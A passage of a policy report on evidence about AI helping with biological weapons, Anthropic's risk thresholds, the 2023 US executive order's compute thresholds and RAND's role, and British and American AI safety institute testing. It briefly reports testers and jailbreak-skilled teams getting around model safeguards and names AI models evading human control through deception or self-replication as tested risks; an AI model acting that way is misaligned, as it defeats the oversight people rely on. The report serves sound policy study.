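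Amodei's testimony and briefings *document* that officials heard the claim in 2023, but they do not show what officials did because of it. Agencies that already worried about biological terrorism might have asked about chatbots without prompting from the AI safety community.

### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much better a person can do a task with an AI model than with other tools. Researchers usually measure it by comparing a group that has only the internet with a group that also has a model. If 10 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 20 of 100 succeed when they also have the model, the risk ratio is 2, so the model doubled the success rate. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

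Whether a study finds that AI could help people make biological weapons depends on who takes part, what they have to do, which model they use, whether its safeguards are on, and how good the participants are at getting useful answers from it. A study of students, for example, may reveal little about what a trained virologist could do with the same model.

### Two studies in January 2024

RAND ran the first of these comparisons, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Small teams played malicious groups and wrote plans for a biological attack. RAND divided twelve teams of three among four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two each had the internet and one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Three more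 teams with different mixes of experience brought the total to 15.

Eight experts scored the plans from 1 to 9, four of them for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores using the geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that a plan could not do well by being strong in only one area. For example, a team that scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology got an overall score of √(4.50 × 1.25), or about 2.37.

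The teams with models averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 per cent of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. The best plan came from an extra team of people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, but they earned their biology score mostly by reading the scientific literature.

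The study by Mouton and colleagues was weak evidence in either direction. Only four of the twelve main teams worked without a model, and a team's makeup seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the results partly reflected that model's safeguards. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

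*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study by OpenAI, tested individuals instead of teams. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Participants had up to five hours to answer written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it. The difference in the other group was 0.25 points, and neither difference was statistically significant.

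Experts gained more from GPT-4 than beginners did, but this may be because the experts used a special version that lacked safeguards and answered dangerous questions directly.

OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift" and warned against relying on statistical significance alone. With 100 participants, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and nobody had agreed how large an effect would be worrying. With a danger on this scale, missing a real effect could be a worse mistake than reporting one that isn't there, which is the error scientists usually take care to avoid.

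Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both organizations might have overstated their conclusions. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, although its study covered only planning. Both studies are now outdated because they tested models from 2023, and neither included laboratory work.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

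The first large study of practical work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represented the skills needed to produce a virus. The judges did not know who had used a model.

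The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a risk ratio of 0.79. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result was compatible with the models either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval was so wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

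The study found some signs of a smaller benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

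The trial is still the best public evidence on novices. It makes it seem unlikely that the models of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist within two months. It also undermines the common practice of inferring danger from a model's score on a written test. The leading models already beat experts on such tests, yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

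The trial's funding also counts in its favour. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity grantmaker, and each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, and they published a result that gave little support to the warnings. By Haas's test, the people who funded and ran the trial behaved in this instance like an epistemic community, not an interest group.

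### What the trial leaves open

A null result on old models cannot settle the question for new ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 when the trial was almost three-quarters over, and by the time Hong and colleagues published, companies had replaced most of the tested models. Participants would probably also use such tools better with more practice, since 40 per cent of those given models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Real attackers might be more motivated than paid volunteers, although they would have to find their own materials and laboratory, which the trial supplied.

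By contrast, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND publication by Brent and McKelvey (2025), argued that existing models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. RAND thus published opposite conclusions within about two years, though about different generations of models. The trial by Hong and colleagues is stronger evidence on the narrower question of whether novices succeed, because it measured what people could do with a model's help, whereas Brent and McKelvey relied on examples of what models can explain.

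The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, had considered whether AI could help create new biological threats. Their March 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, mainly covered specialised tools trained on biological data, not chatbots. It found that these tools could help design relatively simple things, such as toxins, but could not yet design a new virus from scratch, partly because the necessary data did not exist. Anyone with a design would still have to make it in a laboratory. Part of this finding was soon out of date. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that they had used AI to design the complete genomes of working viruses, with a known virus as a template. Those viruses infect only bacteria, so they are far from being weapons.

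### Anthropic's thresholds and who checks them

By 2026 the most important judgements about biological risk came from the companies themselves. Anthropic sets out its own in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that ties safeguards to what a model can do. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic described as follows in September 2026:

- **CB-1:** the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.
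- **CB-2:** the model could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds correspond roughly to the older distinction between access and novelty. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either.

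The November decision relied partly on exercises in which teams of specialists used the model on difficult research problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

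These numbers suggest that the model saves experts a great deal of time but does not yet replace their judgement. They are less reliable than results from a randomised trial because they depend on estimates of what people could have done without the model. In the 2025 laboratory trial, people without access to models became more confident over time that models would have helped them, while people with access became less confident.

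Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticizes AI companies, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. But he wanted to know what result would have crossed it, and he doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability. Without a stated cut-off, outsiders can't tell whether a company has applied its rule consistently.

Anthropic also writes the rule, and on 26 May 2026 it revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The following month, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the revised threshold. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the wording changed from a model that could "significantly help" to one that could "functionally substitute" for experts. The new wording sounds harder to meet. This does not prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid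 reaching it, and the company published the change with the edits marked. But an AI company can change its own limit, while Nvidia had to redesign a chip to stay below the limit that the government had set under the chip controls.

Outsiders provide some checks on these decisions. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Constantin reported that the trust had not requested one as of August. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, found that the September verdict rested mostly on exercises with human testers, and called for third-party evaluations and independent risk assessments. The review could draw only on evidence that Anthropic had made public.

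According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic has promised to keep filters, access controls and security measures on any model that reaches the thresholds, whatever its competitors do. That is why Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical researchers have to apply to use the less restricted Mythos.

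Safeguards can also lapse. According to Constantin's article, Anthropic disclosed in its own risk report that its biological weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

Anthropic has sometimes added protections before deciding that a model had crossed a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, therefore proposes warning levels below the main ones, based on which obstacles a model removes for an attacker. These would make the decisions easier to follow, but someone would still have to write and check the new levels.

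### Acting before proof

Critics of the biological weapons claim can argue that officials acted on a forecast from a company whose evidence they could not examine, then kept their policy when the first public evidence did not support it. Amodei testified in July 2023, and President Biden's executive order, which included provisions on biology, followed in October. Three months later, RAND and OpenAI published studies that found no significant effect. The computer scientist Andrew Ng complained of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in the title of a statement that Mouton and colleagues cite as one side of the debate.

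The usual reply is that proof may arrive too late. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make this point about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of such models, but argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake" because a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) also warns that waiting for definitive evidence may carry risks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, paid for that report.

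The reply is convincing for measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as testing models or filtering dangerous requests. It is weaker for burdensome or permanent restrictions, because the same reasoning could justify them for almost any imagined catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking of any proposal what evidence would challenge the risk behind it, and whether that evidence will arrive in time to change course. It also says that agencies should be able to evaluate claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances.

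Amodei's 2023 forecast can be judged by that standard, since the two to three years he gave ended in July 2026. The studies of January 2024 did not contradict him, because he had said that the models of the time were unreliable and was predicting what later ones would do. The laboratory trial took place at the start of his window, and it counts against the strongest reading of the forecast, in which AI gives an ordinary person everything needed for an attack. Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5, near the end of the window, supports a weaker reading, in which AI gives meaningful help to people with some training. But no public trial as large as Hong and colleagues' has tested how much models as capable as Mythos 5 help novices.

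Experts may also be a more pressing concern than novices. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). The physician and journalist Céline Gounder counted five such cases, and she emphasized in *Anthropic report* (2026) that no law had required the company to act.

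## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require the largest American AI developers to tell the government what they were training and how their models had done in safety tests. The requirement lasted about a year, from early 2024 until President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, which Jason Matheny had led since 2022, helped the White House with the order in the same year that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million. The White House weakened most of the six recommendations a RAND scientist had made to the Senate and left one out of the relevant section, so Senator Ted Cruz's later claim that the order captured all six is too strong. But the order kept the RAND testimony's threshold of 10^26 operations unchanged, and state law still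 uses it.

### What companies had to report

The reporting rules were a small part of the order, taking up a few paragraphs of section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023). Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies. The order also dealt with workers, civil rights and the government's own use of AI.

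Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the White House relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. The stated aim was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The power to demand information suited reporting rules but would have been a weak basis for licensing models or blocking their release, which limited what any adviser could get from an executive order.

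The rules covered "dual-use foundation models". The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined these as models that are trained on broad data, generally without human labels, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and work in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model. By including evasion of human control, the order, unlike the chip controls of a year earlier, addressed the fear that AI might escape that control.

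Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on such tests, the results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence "real or virtual events", and self-replication. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

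A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. A developer does know roughly how much computation a training run will take. The White House therefore set numerical thresholds, to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own:

- more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a model;
- more than 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA;
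- a capacity of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data centre with fast internal links.

### Working out which models counted

A simple rule gives the computation for a typical language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads. For each training token, each parameter is used in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the model. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. Two trillion more tokens would bring the total to about 1.02 × 10^26, and the developer would have to report.

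The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of DNA would need 1.2 × 10^23 operations, enough to exceed the biological threshold, though a chatbot of the same size would fall far below the general threshold.

The cluster threshold was consistent with the one for models. A cluster with the specified capacity, if it ran perfectly, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. It would also be enormous, requiring about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

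The weakness of these numbers is that they measure the computation used to train a model rather than its ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, alarmed many people in Washington anyway when it came out on the day Trump revoked the order.

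### Where the threshold came from

For about five years, researchers had been treating training computation as something to measure and then to regulate. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, showed that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every few months. The 2020 paper that presented the scaling laws connected computation to performance and popularised the rule of six. In January 2021 Saif Khan of CSET suggested that chip sellers should report their AI customers to the government.

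Two papers in 2023 came closer to the order. In March, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described how inspectors could check for secret training runs above an agreed size. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model's weights, and the developer would have to show records that explained them. In July, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and many co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards and reporting to regulators, and discussed training computation as a practical way to decide which models to cover. Most of this work came from the AI safety community or people close to it.

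Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, suggested to senators on 19 September 2023 that security rules apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (Alstott 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). He described such models as several times larger than any system yet made. The executive order issued six weeks later included the same number.

That match is good evidence of a connection, but it doesn't show who chose the number. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so anyone looking for a round number just above existing models would probably have picked 10^26. The White House had announced in July that it was preparing an order, so Alstott may have known which number officials were considering, in which case his figure could have come from them. He did not mention a separate threshold for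 biological models, so his testimony cannot have been the only source. RAND's influence on the general threshold is *probable*.

### Alstott's six recommendations and section 4

Alstott spoke to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. The other two witnesses were Gregory Allen of CSIS and Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-136*, 2023). Matheny had addressed the parent committee in March (Matheny, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, 2023).

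Alstott told the senators that existing models could already help non-state groups carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics, which was more than RAND's own experiment supported four months later. He then made six recommendations, which compare with section 4 as follows:

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Require owners of clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips to report them, secure them and identify customers doing very large computations | Reports on much larger clusters; identity checks and reports for foreign customers of cloud services; no security standard | Partly adopted |
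| Require security procedures for models above 10^26 operations | Developers report what security they have; no minimum | Reduced to reporting |
| Require independent assessment before, during and after training, with power to hold back unsafe models | Developers report their own red-team results; government develops guidance and testing tools; no power to hold back a model | Mostly not adopted |
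| Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | No safe harbour | Not adopted |
| Require sellers of synthetic DNA and the machines that make it to identify customers | A framework to encourage screening of purchases and customers, which federally funded researchers' suppliers must follow | Partly adopted |
| Require screening of DNA fragments above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | Standards and stress tests for screening; no length given | Partly adopted |

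Section 4 of the order covers five of the six subjects Alstott raised, but it adopts none of his six recommendations in full. Ten thousand A100s perform about 3 × 10^18 operations per second, roughly a thirtieth of the cluster capacity at which the order applied. Alstott's most ambitious idea was independent assessments, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The Defense Production Act gave the White House little basis for this idea. Where he wanted the government to impose requirements on companies, the White House often settled for a report or encouragement.

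Several provisions also had an obvious source outside RAND. In his message to Congress (*House Document 118-75*), Biden presented the rules for cloud providers as an extension of an emergency order Trump issued on 19 January 2021. The health department had published voluntary guidance on DNA screening in 2010. In July 2023 seven AI companies had promised the White House that they would protect unreleased model weights and test their models for biological, cyber and self-replication risks. The order's list of tests closely follows those promises.

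### Cruz's letter to RAND

Cruz made his claim about the six recommendations in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He asked RAND to explain its role, identify everyone who had worked on the order, and list its federal grants for research on AI or misinformation.

The letter is openly partisan. Cruz sent it less than eight weeks before the presidential election, mocked Vice President Kamala Harris as the "AI Czar", and described section 4 as a plan to control speech. The reporting rules contain nothing about users' opinions. The phrase about influencing "real or virtual events" corresponds to an item in the companies' July 2023 promises about models that use tools and control physical systems, although the phrase may sound like a reference to propaganda. A different part of section 4 did deal with labelling AI-generated content.

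Cruz also told Matheny that "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but this was out of date. The page he cited, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, lists Matheny as one of the first trustees in September 2023, with a one-year term. Anthropic later explained, in a notice quoted in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), that Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Cruz's underlying concern still applies, because Matheny was a trustee when Biden signed the order and Anthropic was one of the few companies likely to fall under it. Trustees had no financial stake in the company, but they had a duty to its mission.

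Democrats as well as Republicans were concerned about RAND's place in AI policy. In December 2023, House Science Committee leaders from both parties wrote to NIST about how it would fund AI safety research, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). VentureBeat connected their concern to a possible research partnership between NIST and RAND.

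### RAND's money and its account of its role

Cruz's figure for the grants was correct. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, which Matheny used for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists the same two purposes for a further $10.5 million given in October, along with RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. Matheny could spend both gifts at his discretion. RAND received at least four more gifts after the order, worth $16 million in total, including $2.5 million listed for May 2025 in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025).

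The October gift came too late to pay for much work on the order, which Biden signed that month. The April gift could have paid for some, since its research fund was meant to inform policymakers about emerging technology, but no public record connects it to the order.

Accounts of RAND's role differ mainly in emphasis. According to Cruz's summary, Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" drafts, especially for section 4 of the order. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* (2025), a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it.

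An outside expert might calculate how many models a reporting threshold would cover, or write a paragraph that officials then edit. If officials had already decided to require reports, neither contribution means the expert created the policy. An expert who persuades officials that they need a threshold has much more influence. Choosing the number falls in between, because it looks like a technical detail but determines which companies must report. RAND's drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them with the order's final text.

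Policymakers asked for help, but this does not prove that their interest arose independently, because they had recently been colleagues of the people advising them. Matheny and Alstott had both worked at the National Security Council and the White House science office before joining RAND. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan for the White House and assigned him to help write AI policy.

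Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, rejected the idea that officials had depended on this network. He told VentureBeat that they had been tracking AI risks long before effective altruists arrived in Washington. Views also differed within RAND, where the sociologist Marek Posard called debates over effective altruism a distraction from AI policy.

RAND says it helped with the order, and it probably wrote particular passages in section 4. Without RAND, the White House would most likely still have required some reporting, given what companies had already promised in July. The thresholds, and perhaps the attention to computing clusters, are more likely to have depended on experts from RAND or the wider compute governance field.

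### Security levels for model weights

RAND had a clearer influence on how companies think about protecting model weights. Training a frontier model is expensive, but a thief who copies the weights has the whole model and can remove its safeguards. Alstott had recommended security rules for this reason.

Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre on biological and technological risks, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that the order's provisions on model weights were already part of AI companies' voluntary commitments. He said that neither he nor his centre had known about the order. His denial does not settle RAND's role, because Alstott co-wrote Nevo's research on securing weights and, according to Politico, was also helping the White House.

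Nevo, Alstott and their colleagues published the full version of that research in May 2024, as *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to tampering with hardware, and set out five security levels according to the attacker each should stop:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
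| 4 | Leading state hacking units in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations |

At the middle security levels, a company would keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer employees access to them, and prepare for a disloyal insider. Nevo and his colleagues thought companies could not reach the top level without help from national security agencies.

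Google DeepMind explicitly adopted this scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. RAND's influence on Anthropic is less clear, since Anthropic had published its own security tiers in September 2023, before RAND's levels existed. The standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop most criminal groups but not sophisticated insiders, which puts it slightly below RAND's level 3.

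Companies would have guarded their weights to some extent anyway. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told VentureBeat that his company did so because of the business risk and that he saw no existential threat from language models. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs cited trade secrets and doubted that weights were the main thing bad actors needed. Commercial caution explains protection against competitors and criminals better than it explains planning for attacks by foreign intelligence services. RAND's scale gave companies a common way to describe defending against such attacks.

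### After the revocation

The Trump White House said it revoked the order because the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The reporting duty ended before it had covered many models. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training computation, estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took several times 10^26 operations to train, but xAI released it in February 2025, a few weeks after the revocation.

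Some of the order's work continued, including a study it had commissioned from the National Academies on AI and biology, which was published in 2025. The White House science office had issued the framework for DNA screening in April 2024. The framework initially applied to fragments of at least 200 nucleotides, and the minimum was due to fall to 50, Alstott's figure, in October 2026. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework.

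The Biden administration had also tried to use the threshold to protect model weights. Its diffusion framework of January 2025 required export licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration rescinded the framework before companies had to comply.

The threshold lasted longer in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The legislators probably took that phrase from the executive order, which uses the same words, whereas Alstott had written only "operations". They also counted computation used to refine a model after its initial training. Developers of models above the threshold must disclose safety information, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing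 catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same number.

The European Union chose a lower threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks. Training the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 10% less computation than the American threshold but nine times the European one. European negotiators agreed on their threshold in December 2023, soon after Biden's order. They had their own advisers and a law already in progress, so RAND's influence on the European threshold is only *possible*.

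The National Security Agency uses a classified evaluation process to decide which models Trump's 2026 order covers, according to Defense One (2026). The order does not rely on a published amount of computation. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily.

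## The British and American AI safety institutes

President Biden's 2023 order made developers report the results of their own safety tests. To check those results, a government needed staff who could run such tests and companies willing to share unreleased models. Britain began looking for both in April 2023, and the United States followed in November. The two institutes hired from the same small field and at first did much the same work. By November 2026, the British institute's budget was about eight times that of the American institute. The American institute had no permanent director, reported informally to the White House and, according to press reports, had been told to stop publishing its tests.

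### Britain's taskforce

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. They renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and made it the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) says the British process heavily influenced the American and Japanese institutes.

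Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, ran the taskforce. Two months before his appointment he had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race to "God-like AI", so ministers knew his views when they chose him. His first advisers included the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities. The head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also sat on the advisory board, so security officials were involved long before the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute.

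The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still has leaders from both intelligence and AI companies. Its interim director was GCHQ's chief AI officer. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to the government's supercomputers.

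Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to make rules or stop a release, so it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under agreements those companies signed with the British government. It also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that this closeness to industry, while productive, might affect the institute's impartiality.

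### An American institute without its own budget

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute during the week of the Bletchley summit. The Commerce Department placed the institute inside NIST, its standards agency. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, came from the White House in February 2024. She described herself in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024) as "one of the driving forces" behind Biden's order. She thought NIST suited the work because its scientists already combined research with practical guidance. The institute's first draft guidance on preventing misuse had seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, none of them binding.

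Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025 and describes it in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025). He recalls that Congress never authorized or funded the institute, so it was funded with "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. Araujo and colleagues put that funding at $10 million for 2024 and 2025. Reich thinks one of his main qualifications was that he was on loan from Stanford and so cost the government nothing. By the summer of 2024 the team had 20 to 25 people.

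Christiano joined on the same day as Reich and became head of AI safety. He had already advised the British taskforce, so he had a documented role in both institutes. His appointment brought the AI safety community's approach to testing into NIST, an agency with decades of experience in measurement but little with frontier models.

### Why companies agreed to government tests

In Reich's account, the White House persuaded the leading developers to accept testing and then created the institute to design and run the tests. The tests mainly covered biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that might copy themselves. He doubts the companies needed much persuading. A company whose model had been through government tests could deny "grading our own homework", and it might have some protection from liability if the model later contributed to a disaster.

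Reich took no part in those negotiations, so his explanation is an informed guess. The companies' public promises in July 2023 mentioned testing by independent experts, not by a government agency. The American institute did not sign its first formal access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, until August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. But the companies' later behaviour fits his account, since none had left the voluntary arrangement by the time he resigned. The companies also had an incentive to treat a narrow test as general approval, though Reich and his colleagues kept insisting that they were "not a safety certification agency".

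Reich also describes how the AI safety community made its ideas acceptable to security officials. Around 2015 its members talked about "existential risk", which he thinks was poor politics. Later they talked about "catastrophic risk" and showed officials demonstrations of how a model might help with biological weapons, which he says worked. Reich knows the community well because he sat on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell when Open Philanthropy grew out of it, but he admits that he cannot name anyone who carried out such a strategy. Dario Amodei's Senate testimony is better evidence, because he said openly that he was approaching distant dangers through nearer ones.

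The AI safety community probably influenced what the institutes tested. The American government would most likely have set up some testing body anyway, since Biden's order called for guidance on red-team tests and NIST had already written a framework for managing AI risks. But without Christiano and his colleagues, such a body might have paid less attention to whether a model could copy itself or escape control.

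### Two joint tests

The institutes' first joint test of a model before its release shows how the August 2024 agreements worked. Anthropic gave both institutes an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it on 22 October 2024. Each institute ran its own tests in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. They compared the results with those of earlier models and shared their findings with Anthropic.

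The institutes published a joint report on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model to the public. The model solved about a third of a public set of hacking challenges, about as many as the best earlier model. The American testers got around most of the safeguards they tested. The institutes did not say in the report whether Anthropic should have released the model, and neither could have prevented the release.

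In July 2026 the institutes tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already released. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. In the first, models tried to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the software, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

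The second exercise simulated a break-in to a company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the average number of steps is more informative. The simulated network also had no defenders, and triggering an alarm carried no penalty.

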